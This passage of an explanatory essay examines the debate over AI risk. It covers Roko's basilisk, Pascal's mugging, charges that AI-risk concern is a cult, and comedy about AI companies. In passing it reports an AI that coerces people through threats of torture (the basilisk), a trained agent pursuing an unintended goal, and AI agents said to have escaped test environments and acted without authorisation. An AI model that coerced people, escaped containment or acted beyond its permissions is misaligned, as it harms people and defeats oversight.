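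Companies are also easier to restrain than the AI in the thought experiment, because staff can refuse orders and courts can break up a firm. In 2003, Bostrom excluded corporations from his definition of superintelligence because they are not integrated enough to count as a single intellect and do many things worse than one person can. Even if Chiang is right about capitalism, his argument doesn't settle whether a far more capable machine would be harder to stop.

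### How Roko's basilisk is supposed to work

Roko Mijic posted his argument on LessWrong in July 2010. It relies on an unusual decision theory, which the Alignment Forum's *Roko's basilisk* explains with the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so standard decision theory recommends it, and two players who follow that theory get $1 each.

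Now suppose you are playing against an exact copy of yourself. You will both make the same choice, so cooperating gets you $10 and defecting gets you $1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, had proposed a "timeless" decision theory under which players cooperate in cases like this. Neither player's choice causes the other's, but each can predict what the other will do. Philosophers call such an arrangement acausal. Roko applied the same reasoning to a threat made across time:

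1. People may one day build a superintelligent AI that acts on humanity's deepest wishes. It would want to have existed as early as possible, since it could prevent disasters.
2. The AI cannot change the past. But people alive now can think about what it will do, and if they expect it to punish those who did not help, they have a reason to help.
3. The AI therefore seems to gain by being the kind of AI that carries out this punishment, even though its victims made their choices before it existed. Roko imagined it punishing people who knew about existential risks and gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them.
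4. The threat can influence only people who have thought about it, so they would be the main targets. In that case merely reading the argument puts a person in danger.

The name comes from the last step, since a basilisk is a mythical reptile that kills with a glance. In many retellings, including *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020), the AI tortures a copy of the person, which matters only if harm to a copy counts as harm to the original.

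### Why the threat fails

The AI would gain nothing by carrying out the punishment, because once it exists, people have already helped or not helped, and torturing them would use up resources without changing that. In 2014 Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to Roko's basilisk. He accepted that some unusual decision theories, including his own, allow an agent to keep a promise or carry out a threat after doing so has stopped being useful. But even under those theories people have to believe the threat, and the AI would do best if they believed it and the AI then did nothing. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth knew enough about how the AI would reason to rule out a bluff, which would take very detailed knowledge.

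People can also decide never to give in to blackmail. If the AI can predict that a threat will not change what they do, it has no reason to make one. Nobody has proved that a good decision theory would always resist blackmail, or shown that one would give in.

Roko's argument also gives no reason to obey the AI it describes rather than other possible AIs with conflicting demands. One might punish everyone who helped build Roko's AI, and another might punish anyone who gave in to threats. Philosophers have long made the same objection to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Many possible gods could demand incompatible things.

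Roko assumed that an AI acting on humanity's deepest wishes would torture people for not donating. Yudkowsky thought this was obviously wrong, because most people do not want anyone tortured for that.

### How a deleted post became famous

Yudkowsky soon replied to Roko, partly in capital letters, and called him an idiot. He then deleted the post and banned the subject from LessWrong for about five years. In 2014 he said that he had never thought Roko's version was right. He had worried that somebody might find a variant that worked, and he thought readers had nothing to gain from seeing it. He also admitted that he had "very foolishly yelled" at Roko and failed to make clear that he disagreed with him.

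The ban drew attention to the post and stopped people who had rejected the argument from explaining why on their own site. Within months, an anonymous editor had written on RationalWiki, a website that criticises pseudoscience, that LessWrong's leaders were protecting readers from an idea too horrible to know: "Yes they really do believe that." RationalWiki later published a separate article on the subject, *Roko's basilisk*. A 2021 copy is more careful, stating that LessWrong's main contributors disclaim the basilisk but accept many of the ideas behind it.

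In July 2014, David Auerbach introduced the story to a much larger audience in *Slate*, under the headline "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time". He wrote that at least some LessWrong members believed all its premises, and he repeated a friend's joke that believing in it might be a "referendum on autism". According to the Alignment Forum's account, neither Auerbach nor later writers gave any evidence of such belief beyond the ban, although the ban made evidence hard to collect.

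Celebrity gossip then spread the idea of Roko's basilisk further. The musician Grimes had put a character called "Rococo Basilisk" in a 2015 music video. Elon Musk thought of the same pun in 2018, found that she had already used it, and wrote to her. The Conversation credited the thought experiment with bringing the couple together. In 2020, *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* described it as basically a meme for mocking LessWrong, or technology enthusiasts in general. Reporters later connected it with the Zizians, a violent group on the fringe of the rationalist community.

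Writers still use the basilisk against people who warn about AI. In his Defector column, Albert Burneko uses it to mock Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger, whose extinction warnings he finds "laughable on their face". He presents the basilisk as a reason to help build the AI, and compares it with the way AI company staff treat the technology as inevitable. He argues that people could instead refuse to allow any technology that might kill everyone. That is a serious position, but it is closer to Roko's own than Burneko's readers would guess, because Roko also concluded that people should not build the AI he described. The blog post *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* uses the basilisk to discredit Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* because the idea came from his website. Yudkowsky ran the website, but he rejected the idea and removed it.

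### How many people took it seriously?

Roko's basilisk frightened some people. Roko wrote in 2010 that one person at the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky's research organisation, had had terrible nightmares about the idea. The RationalWiki editor who started the separate article on the basilisk said he did it because LessWrong readers kept emailing him, worried about the idea even though they knew it was silly.

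Better figures come from a 2016 survey of LessWrong's current and former readers. Of the 1,469 people who answered a question about whether Roko's argument is correct, 72% said no, 23% thought it was correct in some sense but that its conclusions did not apply for other reasons, and 5% (75 people) said yes. Eight of those 75 had also said that they did not know what the thought experiment was, and surveys usually attract some joke answers. About a fifth of respondents had felt at least a moment of anxiety about it, but only 6% (93 of 1,518) had ever worried for as long as a day. At the time of the survey, 89 people said they were worrying about it, though 60 of them added that they worry about everything.

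The survey's respondents chose to take part, and some believers might have hidden their belief out of embarrassment. Still, a community that lived in fear of the basilisk would be unlikely to give these answers. The survey suggests that a small minority accepted the argument and that it seriously distressed a few people.

The basilisk was never part of the case for AI safety. Roko wanted to discredit Yudkowsky's proposal for a friendly AI. When another user said that threats of torture would bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side. Critics have accused the institute of profiting from the fear. In the survey, people who accepted the argument were about twice as likely as others to have donated to the institute, but they gave roughly 5% of the money, in line with their share of respondents. People who worry about AI in general are more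 likely both to donate and to take the basilisk seriously, so the higher donation rate does not show that the threat raised money.

### Pascal's mugging

Some critics who know the basilisk is a side issue think the main argument for AI risk has a similar fault. They compare it to Pascal's mugging, a puzzle about expected value (the size of an outcome multiplied by its probability) that Yudkowsky named in 2007.

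Suppose a stranger asks you for $10 and promises to use magic to give you a quadrillion dollars (10<sup>15</sup>) tomorrow. You estimate a one in a trillion (10<sup>-12</sup>) chance that the promise is true. The expected gain is 10<sup>15</sup> × 10<sup>-12</sup> = $1,000, far more than $10, so a person who always maximises expected value should pay. The stranger can always raise the promise to offset your doubt. If you lower your estimate to one in a quintillion (10<sup>-18</sup>), promising a million times as much makes the expected gain $1,000 again. Most people conclude that nobody should pay, but philosophers disagree about which step is wrong.

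An argument about AI can take the same form. If a project has a one in a billion chance of preventing human extinction, and humanity's survival would mean a quadrillion future people, the project saves a million lives in expectation. A donor who follows the rule should prefer it to a health programme that is certain to save 10,000 people, even though nobody can check the probability or the future population. Bostrom made a much milder version of this argument in 2003, when he wrote that superintelligence deserves serious consideration even if the chance of its arriving soon is small. He was asking for attention, which is a smaller request than a donor's whole budget.

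The usual reply is that the probabilities in the AI debate are not tiny. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) quote Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years, and his later remark that the risk is above 50%. They expect extinction if companies build superintelligence with anything like current methods. With probabilities this high, the argument does not need a quadrillion future people. Homeowners insure against fires that are less than 5% likely, and a 5% chance of killing the eight billion people alive today amounts to 400 million expected deaths.

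This reply answers the charge that the argument has the wrong form, but it depends on the estimates being informative, and Hinton has called any such figure a wild guess. Someone who thinks the true chance is one in a billion will still feel mugged, and will suspect that the argument persuades only because the stakes are huge. Ball argues in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that debating the numbers already concedes too much, because the AI industry set the terms of the debate. Even when the chance of a catastrophe is large, the chance that a particular donation prevents it can be minute, just as a single vote is very unlikely to decide a national election. A government has much less reason to worry about this than a single donor does, because its decisions can affect the whole industry.

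The label also turns up where it fits badly. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes three major incidents in which AI agents escaped their test environments and carried out unauthorised actions. The website Techdirt filed the article under "Pascal's-AI-wager", but the incidents had already happened, so readers did not have to multiply a tiny probability by an enormous harm to take an interest in them.

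### Did the examples cost the field credibility?

The *Slate* article plausibly hurt the reputation of Yudkowsky's readers, because it caricatured them in front of a large audience, and Jazaieri and Rucker found that caricature lowers a person's reputation more than direct criticism does. In the 2016 LessWrong survey, 253 people said that thought experiments like the basilisk are dangerous because they "make everybody involved look foolish", more than the 199 who saw any danger in the decision theory itself. But the survey only recorded how LessWrong's members thought they looked to outsiders, and didn't measure what outsiders thought.

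The Alignment Forum's account discusses the problem in terms of "weirdness points", Peter Hurford's idea that promoting several strange ideas at once makes listeners less likely to take any of them seriously. The basilisk combined long-term AI risk with acausal bargaining and simulated torture, and might well have put off a conventional computer scientist. The writer Ozy Frantz disagrees with the advice to look normal, arguing that people who seem odd from the start attract an audience open to odd ideas. Both writers argue from experience and offer no data.

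AI risk became a respectable subject despite any harm the jokes did. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, the same year as the *Slate* article, and Hinton and other leading AI scientists later signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Their support might have come sooner without the jokes, but the jokes made little difference if that support depended almost entirely on how fast AI improved.

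Defenders of odd thought experiments point out that science and philosophy are full of them. In *Will AI really turn us into paperclips?* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2026), Erik Larson recalls that Einstein imagined running alongside a beam of light, and that Leibniz imagined walking inside a thinking machine as if it were a mill. Larson nevertheless thinks we learn more from the paperclip maximiser about our own intuitions and fears than about AI. A thought experiment can show that a possibility is coherent, but not how likely it is. Einstein's idea became physics because it led to a theory that others could test.

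The argument for using paperclips as the example is that they are dull. LessWrong's *Paperclip maximizer* explains that the goal stirs little emotion, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, so nobody is tempted to think that the AI has good or evil motives. Walsh's *AI's 'King Midas' problem* (2026) illustrates a badly chosen goal with a less comical example, the king who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold. But Midas was greedy, and a reader may decide that he deserved what he got. If the goal were to cure cancer, a reader might wonder whether the cure was worth the harm. Paperclips avoid both misunderstandings because nobody cares about them, but this also makes the example funny.

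## Why is concern about AI risk called a cult, and is the charge fair?

People who call concern about AI risk a cult usually mean that the beliefs resemble a religion, that the ideas come from a disreputable ideology, or that groups of believers treat their members the way cults do. A person can accept one of these claims and reject the others, and each needs different evidence.

### A religion for programmers?

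The computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared belief in machine minds to a new religion in "The First Church of Robotics", a 2010 essay for the *New York Times*. In a 2014 conversation called "The Myth of AI", his main concern was who benefits. He said that in many religions, people gave up power to serve a god and in practice served its priests. He thought talk of machine minds did something similar, because it hides the people whose work the machines depend on. Automatic translation programs, for example, draw on huge numbers of translations by people who are not paid for that use.

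The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gave the comparison its best-known form in *Superintelligence* (2016), a talk he published on his website, Idle Words. He called the belief "Religion 2.0". In his account, atheists who could never accept God imagine building something with the same powers, which will turn out to be either kind or a devil. They believe that everybody must act now and that the movement needs money. He counted four ways the ideas promise immortality, from medical nanotechnology to an AI that rebuilds the dead from recordings and other people's memories. Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* (2026) recommended the talk to new readers.

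Cegłowski also explained why he thought the resemblance should count. He imagined strangers in robes who come to your door and say that a UFO will visit Earth in two years. They talk for an hour, and you can't find a flaw in their case. If you take what he called the inside view, you judge the argument on its merits and ought to be persuaded, whereas on the outside view you notice the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison, and conclude that they belong to a cult. He thought very clever people can make arguments that others can't fault on the spot, so a listener may do better to judge by form and context.

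The outside view, which judges a claim by the track record of similar claims, is sensible for someone who can't check the argument. Many groups have predicted the end of the world and all of them have been wrong so far, although nobody would have survived to record a correct prediction. But the result depends on which claims we count as similar. Concern about AI looks hopeless when compared with the prophecies of doomsday sects, and much better when compared with scientists' warnings about the ozone layer. In August 2025, the rationalist writer Zack Davis wrote to Cade Metz, a *New York Times* reporter who was working on a book about the rationalist community. Davis told him that people who worry about AI put it in the same class as global warming and asteroid strikes, and that it is a mistake to sort beliefs by the "literary genre" they seem to fit.

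Cegłowski's opening example supports Davis here. Before the first atomic bomb test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. The fear was as apocalyptic as any in religion, yet Cegłowski called it a legitimate concern. The physicists calculated that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, which they could do because they understood the nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody can yet do the equivalent calculation for AI, so neither side can settle the dispute that way.

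Cegłowski complained that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". That was fair in 2016 but is now only partly true. Researchers can test whether a trained system pursues a goal nobody intended, as they did with the agent that went to the coin's old spot, but they still cannot test what a superintelligence would do.

A more recent version of the charge is that believers rely on faith because nothing could prove them wrong. In *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, Internet of Bugs objects that forecasters simply move their dates when events fail to match them, as happened with *AI 2027*. The essay also argues that in a chaotic system such as the weather, differences too small to measure grow until prediction becomes impossible. Because human societies are even more complicated, it argues, no AI could predict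 how humanity would respond to an attack, and the claim that it would be certain to win defies science.

The chaos argument undercuts claims of certainty, but it doesn't show that an AI would probably lose. A chess program beats grandmasters without knowing which moves they will make, because it can find a good reply to whatever they do. The complaint about dates is fair when a forecaster says only that disaster will come eventually. Someone who gives a probability and a date can be scored, like a weather forecaster whose "70% chance of rain" should come true about seven times in ten. Good forecasters should also revise their estimates when new evidence appears. But extinction can happen only once, so observers have to score these forecasters on their predictions about smaller events.

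The anthropologist Beth Singler has studied the religious language that people use about AI. She examined Roko's basilisk as a case of "implicit religion", a scholarly term for secular commitments that work like religious ones. This helps explain why the ideas can move people who have no religion, though Davis thinks the explanation is incomplete. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who promised immortality and superintelligence, fits the religious description much better than Yudkowsky does, but Yudkowsky created a community of people worried about AI. Davis attributes this to arguments that seemed credible to people who already knew science and technology.

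### Gebru and Torres on "TESCREAL"

The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres focus more on where the ideas came from. In a 2024 paper in the journal *First Monday*, they coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements. Transhumanists want to use technology to extend human life and abilities. Extropians and cosmists hope that humanity's descendants will settle space and become new kinds of minds. Singularitarians expect a superhuman intelligence fairly soon, and longtermists hold that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. The other two movements are rationalism and effective altruism.

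Gebru and Torres use the acronym TESCREAL to explain why companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do almost any intellectual task. DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary from the research institute that Gebru founded, traces the goal to twentieth-century Anglo-American eugenics and says that eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread in the movement to build AGI. According to Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, the first eugenicists tried to improve the population by controlling who had children, while genetic engineering offered a way, from the 1990s, to alter people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres treat transhumanism as the link between the two approaches. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word in 1957, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres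 also point to an obsession with IQ, to members who belong to several of the movements at once, and to the tens of billions of dollars that a few rich men have contributed.

Their paper also makes a good safety argument that does not depend on the link to eugenics. Engineers can test a product against its intended job, but there is no complete list of tests for a system meant to do everything. Gebru and Torres conclude that building such a system is inherently unsafe. This puts them closer to some of the people they criticise than the acronym suggests, since Yudkowsky also wants companies to stop building AGI.

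In *More Everything Forever* (2025), the astrophysicist Adam Becker attacks many of the same ideas, which he calls "the ideology of technological salvation". He argues that this ideology reduces every problem to one that technology can solve, which is convenient for people who sell technology, and that it promises an escape from human limits, including death. Much of his case is scientific, such as his argument that settling other planets is far harder than its promoters admit.

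The rationalist writer Ozy Brennan thinks the label is half right. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan agrees that many people in Silicon Valley share assumptions they rarely notice. Yudkowsky thinks AI will probably kill everyone, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks anyone who delays it is responsible for the deaths of sick children. But both believe that human minds are nothing special, that AI is among the most important technologies there are and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or live in space.

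Brennan also thinks the main disagreement is about facts. Whether people put AI or climate change first depends on whether they expect AI to cause extinction within 30 years, whatever they think about the far future. This fits the usual reply to the comparison with Pascal's mugging, which is that the case for worrying about AI does not depend on counting future people.

### The Zizians, Leverage Research and FTX

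Whether these groups behave like cults depends partly on what "cult" means. Spencer Greenberg, host of the podcast Clearer Thinking, guessed on the show that people associate five to ten features with cults, such as a charismatic leader and strong beliefs that wider society rejects. When a group has three or four of these features, people start to call it "cult-y" without asking about the rest. Looking at what particular groups did is more useful.

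The worst case is the Zizians, outsiders' name for a small group around Jack "Ziz" LaSota, a blogger from the fringe of the rationalist community. WHYY's *A year after border agent’s killing, 7 Zizians fight criminal charges* (2026), an Associated Press report, connects the group with six deaths. In 2022, Emma Borhanian, a member, died during an attack on Curtis Lind, a landlord in California. That December, Richard and Rita Zajko, the parents of another member, were shot dead in Pennsylvania. Lind was killed in January 2025, and a few days later Border Patrol agent David Maland and Felix Bauckholt, a member of the group, died in a shootout in Vermont.

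The courts still have to decide who was responsible. The Justice Department's *Seattle Woman Indicted for Murder of U.S. Border Patrol Agent in Vermont* describes the charges against Teresa Youngblut, who allegedly got out of a car during a traffic stop and opened fire without warning. Prosecutors are seeking the death penalty, and she has pleaded not guilty. In June 2026 Pennsylvania prosecutors charged Michelle Zajko, who had earlier denied any role, with murder over her parents' deaths (Ramer, 2026, *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings*). In November, Fenton (2026) reported in *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* that LaSota will represent herself in a federal gun case.

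Accounts differ on how central AI was to the group. Cathell (2026), in *Meet the AI doomsday death cult connected to a cross-country killing spree*, wrote in the *Washington Examiner* that it had "one shared mission: thwarting the rise of artificial intelligence". The Associated Press lists AI as one of several concerns, with veganism, animal rights and gender identity. None of the six people died in an attack on an AI company or researcher. The group was also hostile to the main rationalist organisations. LaSota's first arrest was over a 2019 protest outside a retreat held by one of them, the Center for Applied Rationality.

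*Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Brennan's 2025 essay for the magazine *Asterisk*, draws on interviews with ten people connected to the Zizians and similar groups. Brennan traces the Zizians' violence to an obscure version of decision theory under which a person should always escalate when threatened. Members had argued for it seriously for years before anybody was hurt. Brennan admits that any account of the Zizians is speculative because there are no former members to interview.

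Leverage Research, an organisation close to the rationalists, went wrong in a different way. Its staff tried to build a complete theory of psychology and practised it on each other in sessions that could last hours. According to Brennan, some came to think that mental processes could pass from one person to another through tiny facial expressions. They called these processes "demons", at first as a metaphor. Later many came to believe that the occult was a real way to manipulate the subconscious, and the organisation broke into factions that fought with rituals. Brennan's interviewees did not blame any single leader. Teams with a practical project, such as launching a cryptocurrency, stayed fairly normal, while those that spent their days examining each other did worst.

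Brennan thinks several features of rationalist culture make such groups more likely. Yudkowsky's early essays seem to promise that better thinking will turn readers into an elite who shape humanity's future, which attracts people in serious trouble who want somebody to transform them. Rationalists also admire people who act on the full implications of an idea, even when that means breaking rules, which is dangerous when the idea is wrong. Fear of AI also contributes, because people who expect extinction but lack the skills to work on preventing it may join any group that offers them a part in saving the world.

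Brennan calls the rationalist community as a whole "remarkably functional", with more mutual support and socialising than mind control. Perhaps half a dozen small groups within it developed very strange beliefs, and some of those groups did no serious harm. One interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, but are dysfunctional in more interesting ways. Brennan can't rule this out, because nobody has counted how often such groups form in comparable communities. Brennan also belongs to the community and knew some of the interviewees personally, which explains why the interviews were candid and why an outsider might want a second opinion.

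Brennan observes that members of Leverage Research had to justify or apologise for their employer at rationalist parties, so they went to fewer parties and lost touch with people who might have told them that something was wrong. Brennan advises friends of people in such groups to stay in contact and not make them defend the group. If Brennan is right, outsiders who ridicule a whole movement as a cult could isolate its members further, and isolation is one of the conditions under which real cults develop.

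FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange rather than a cult, did more damage to effective altruism's standing than any of these groups. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran it, was the movement's most famous donor and said he had gone into finance to earn money to give away. His foundation, the FTX Future Fund, promised well over $100 million in 2022, some of it for AI safety, and FTX put about $500 million into Anthropic. The exchange went bankrupt that November with around $8 billion of customers' money missing. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

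The Future Fund's staff resigned within days of the collapse, and many people they had promised money never received it. *Time* reported in 2023 that leaders of effective altruism had heard warnings about Bankman-Fried's conduct years before the collapse. Surveys by Rethink Priorities, a research group within the movement, found that effective altruists were less satisfied with their community afterwards. Few members of the public had heard of effective altruism, so its reputation probably suffered most among journalists, donors and officials. Brennan points out that effective altruists universally condemned the fraud. Their condemnation answers the accusation that they approve of stealing for a good cause, but not the milder criticism that their leaders misjudged a major donor.

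### Who calls whom a cult

In June 2023, Marc Andreessen wrote in "Why AI Will Save the World" that AI risk had become a cult, and placed it in a long Western tradition of sects that expect the apocalypse. He used this to argue that governments should not restrict AI on the believers' advice. His firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests heavily in AI companies, so he stood to lose money from such restrictions. He also objected that the believers had no testable hypothesis and could not say what would prove them wrong, an objection that doesn't depend on the cult charge.

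Journalists in Washington took more interest in the movement's money. In October 2023, *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, a large funder close to effective altruism, was paying through an intermediary for AI policy staff in congressional offices and federal agencies. Critics in the article feared that these staff would steer Congress towards imaginary dangers and away from present ones. Such funding is a legitimate subject for reporters, whatever one thinks of AI. But two months later *Politico* also found that Google, Microsoft and other technology companies were supporting AI advisers in Congress through a different programme, and nobody treated that as evidence that the companies were cults.

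Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, uses "cult" against the people who are building AI. Her "cult of AI" consists of billionaires, above all Elon Musk, who believe that superintelligence will solve humanity's problems and that people may one day upload their minds and merge with it. She thinks they are using their wealth to replace democracy with rule by the rich, and wants the public to resist them. Andreessen would count as a member on this view, since Gebru and Torres include him among the funders of TESCREAL ideas. An official who hears about "the AI cult" therefore can't tell from the phrase alone whether the speaker wants more or less regulation of AI companies.

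Until 2025, Maréchal laughed at these beliefs and thought debating "kooks" was a waste of time because their ideas were so far from reality. She now regrets laughing and considers that reaction dangerous because the people who hold these beliefs have power. She also describes a "chilling effect" on people who work on technology policy. She says political and media elites avoid the subject because it sounds too bizarre, and junior staff conclude from the silence that it cannot matter much. Her account is one person's impression, but it suggests that ridicule can protect its targets by keeping serious critics away.

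### When does it matter who believes something?

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a belief true or false purely by where it came from. The physicist Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began from a single "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest. The astronomer Fred Hoyle disliked the theory partly because it reminded him of the Book of Genesis. Despite the resemblance, astronomers accepted the Big Bang after 1965 because they had detected the radiation it left behind. Morally objectionable origins don't prove an idea wrong either. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also invented statistical regression, which researchers now use to measure racial discrimination.

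Likewise, whether a trained AI system can learn the wrong goal and resist correction doesn't depend on whether the person who first described the problem held distasteful views or shared a house with people who believed in demons. Someone who can follow the argument should check whether its premises are true.

Most people can't check every step, though, and rely partly on what experts say. Facts about a group then matter because they affect how strong its members' agreement is as evidence. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to be worried if a danger is real as if it is not. If ten experts become worried independently, their agreement multiplies the odds that the danger is real by 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024. If nine of them copied the tenth, their agreement only doubles the odds. Expert agreement on AI risk lies somewhere between these extremes, and three kinds of fact help to show where.

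Funding is one basis for the cult charge. Effective altruists have paid for much of AI safety research, so many safety researchers depend on people who already thought the problem was important. This is a reason to discount the researchers' agreement, although it applies equally to researchers whose employers profit when people think AI is safe.

People who already fear AI are more likely to go into AI safety, so a survey of safety researchers would find a lot of worry even if the arguments were poor. The 2023 survey of AI researchers is better evidence because its organisers invited people who had published at leading AI conferences, whatever they thought about safety. AI Impacts, the group that ran the survey, has close ties to the rationalists and effective altruists, which is a reason to check how it worded the questions. But those ties would not explain the median answer of 5%, since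 most respondents did not share them.

The third is what happens to people who disagree. When dissenters lose friends or grants, a group will look more united than it is. Brennan found that many effective altruists defer to more experienced members, so counting heads overstates how many independent opinions there are. But Davis names several people in or near the rationalist community who disagree openly about how soon dangerous AI will arrive. In 2019 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor published "The AI Timelines Scam", an essay about the incentives people have to believe that it will arrive soon. This is only partly reassuring, because disagreement about dates is easier to tolerate than disagreement about whether the danger exists. The word "cult" can also make experts look less worried than they are, if scientists outside the movement keep quiet about their worries to avoid being associated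 with it.

So the cult charge is a reason to give agreement among rationalists and effective altruists less weight than their numbers suggest, but not a reason to think they are wrong.

### Concern outside these groups

Concern about AI risk is decades older than LessWrong and the other movements that critics blame for it. Alan Turing said in a 1951 lecture that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* that if we cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be quite sure that we gave it the purpose we really want.

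Senior scientists with no background in the rationalist movement have also voiced concern about AI risk, and many members of the public and some national security specialists share it. Brennan attributes the rationalists' strange groups to factors such as shared houses and a wish to be a hero, which do not apply to most of these people.

The scientists' views aren't fully independent of the movement, however. Many of them probably first encountered the argument through Bostrom's book or through reporters who had interviewed Yudkowsky's colleagues. Their opinions are still better evidence than the public's, because scientists can compare the argument with what they know about AI systems.

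## Whom does comedy about AI danger mock, and why are the warnings called marketing?

Some comedians mock people who fear AI, some mock the companies that build it while warning about it, and some mock the officials who don't regulate those companies. The target matters because an audience can laugh at a senator for ignoring a danger only if it accepts, at least while the joke lasts, that the danger is real.

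### People who fear AI

The HBO comedy *Silicon Valley* joked about Roko's basilisk in 2018. Gilfoyle, a contemptuous programmer, explains the idea to his boss and says he would like to count as having helped the AI. His only response to this cosmic threat is to cover himself at work. The scene gives viewers no reason to reject the argument except that Gilfoyle looks ridiculous when he acts on it.

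SneerClub, a forum that began on Reddit, exists to mock the rationalists. A member typically posts a rationalist's writing with a sarcastic title, and others add jokes. The forum describes itself to newcomers as "sneer club, not debate club". In 2023, when many Reddit users were protesting against new charges for access to the site's data, regulars set up a second forum on an independent website. David Gerard, who helps run that website, had also written about the basilisk for RationalWiki.

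SneerClub gives a poor picture of the rationalists' writing because it collects the foolish passages, which anyone who publishes millions of words will have. Its members don't pretend to be fair, though, and some know the writing well enough to criticise it in detail. Its readers mostly follow the rationalists already, so the forum probably changes few minds directly. It may matter more as a source of embarrassing quotations for journalists and critics, but nobody seems to have studied this.

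People who worry about AI also make fun of their own side. In September 2025 a spoof website appeared for the "Center for the Alignment of AI Alignment Centers". Researchers use "alignment" to mean making AI pursue the goals its developers intend, and the spoof centre promised to align the researchers. It said it would merge the existing institutes into one final centre, and it offered visitors a tool to found their own AI centre in under a minute. Louis Barclay, one of its creators, had earlier made a spoof product about deepfakes, which are faked images of real people. The technology lawyer Kendra Albert told *The Verge* that the site poked fun at safety researchers who had drifted from problems such as biased models to very theoretical ones.

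The site looked so much like a real institute's that some visitors did not immediately realise it was a joke. Insiders can recognise a fair complaint in it about duplicated effort and self-importance, but outsiders cannot use it to tell a wasteful institute from a useful one.

### Companies that build AI and warn about it

On 26 September 2026 the American sketch show *Saturday Night Live* (SNL) parodied Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The cast member Jane Wickline played him as a guest on the show's mock news programme, where the presenter Michael Che tried to get him to name something good about AI. *I Urge You to Urge Others to Watch the 'SNL' Segment* (Pearl, 2026) compares her Amodei to Gollum, the character in *The Lord of the Rings* who argues with himself, as one half of him has had media training and the other blurts out whatever he fears. He assures Che that AI is a tool and not a weapon,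 then adds that it is a tool for building weapons and says, "I urge you to urge me to stop". He also says that AI is the devil and that he made it, according to *美综艺节目恶搞Anthropic CEO* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

The writers got their laughs by putting both halves of Amodei's public position into one sentence. Earlier that month, the real Amodei had published an essay asking the leading companies to slow down together and governments to regulate them, while Anthropic kept developing more powerful models. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's man of the moment*, thinks the sketch captured how Amodei often frustrates even his allies by calling for a slowdown but speeding ahead on the theory that Anthropic is the best company to lead.

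That position is not necessarily hypocritical. A government can build missiles while proposing a treaty to limit them, if it believes its rivals will build them anyway. But a company that only wanted to win would say the same thing, so outsiders cannot tell Amodei's motive from his position alone. A viewer of the sketch could conclude either that Amodei is reckless about a real danger or that the danger is part of his act.

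Wickline played Amodei again in November, in an SNL sketch where a CIA official teaches technology executives to recognise seductive spies. The sketch was about a spy scandal, not AI danger. *Elon Musk Takes Aim at 'SNL' After Billionaire Sketch* (Cartwright, 2026) quotes the official describing the executives as men who went from "bug-eyed little weirdos to being gods". By then comedians were mocking AI executives for their power and manners, whether or not those executives had warned of any danger. Musk, whom the show also caricatured, criticised the show on X.

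Luca Guadagnino's film *Artificial* takes a much clearer side, mocking the people rushing to build AI and presenting the cautious scientist as sensible. It tells the story of OpenAI through co-founder Ilya Sutskever, whom Sam Altman lures away from Google. Geoffrey Hinton appears as the teacher and boss who wants to know that powerful AI is safe before anyone builds it. Altman pushes OpenAI to grow at the expense of its ideals until Sutskever has to stand up to him. The A.V. Club's *Artificial doesn’t pull punches in its scathingly comic look at OpenAI’s origins* describes Altman as a manipulative Bond villain and says the film treats sceptics like Hinton as having a point.

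Audiences may still not take it that way. *Artificial* reminded Ryan of *The Wolf of Wall Street*, Martin Scorsese's film about a crooked stockbroker, and of the argument over whether Scorsese had made his crooks look cool (*In 'Artificial,' Luca Guadagnino Thinks We Are All Pretty Much Screwed*, 2026). *Artificial* premiered at the New York Film Festival on 5 October 2026, and only festival audiences and critics have seen it so far. Amazon, which has a partnership with OpenAI, had dropped the film that summer, and the distributor Neon plans to release it in American cinemas at Christmas.

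### Officials who leave the companies alone

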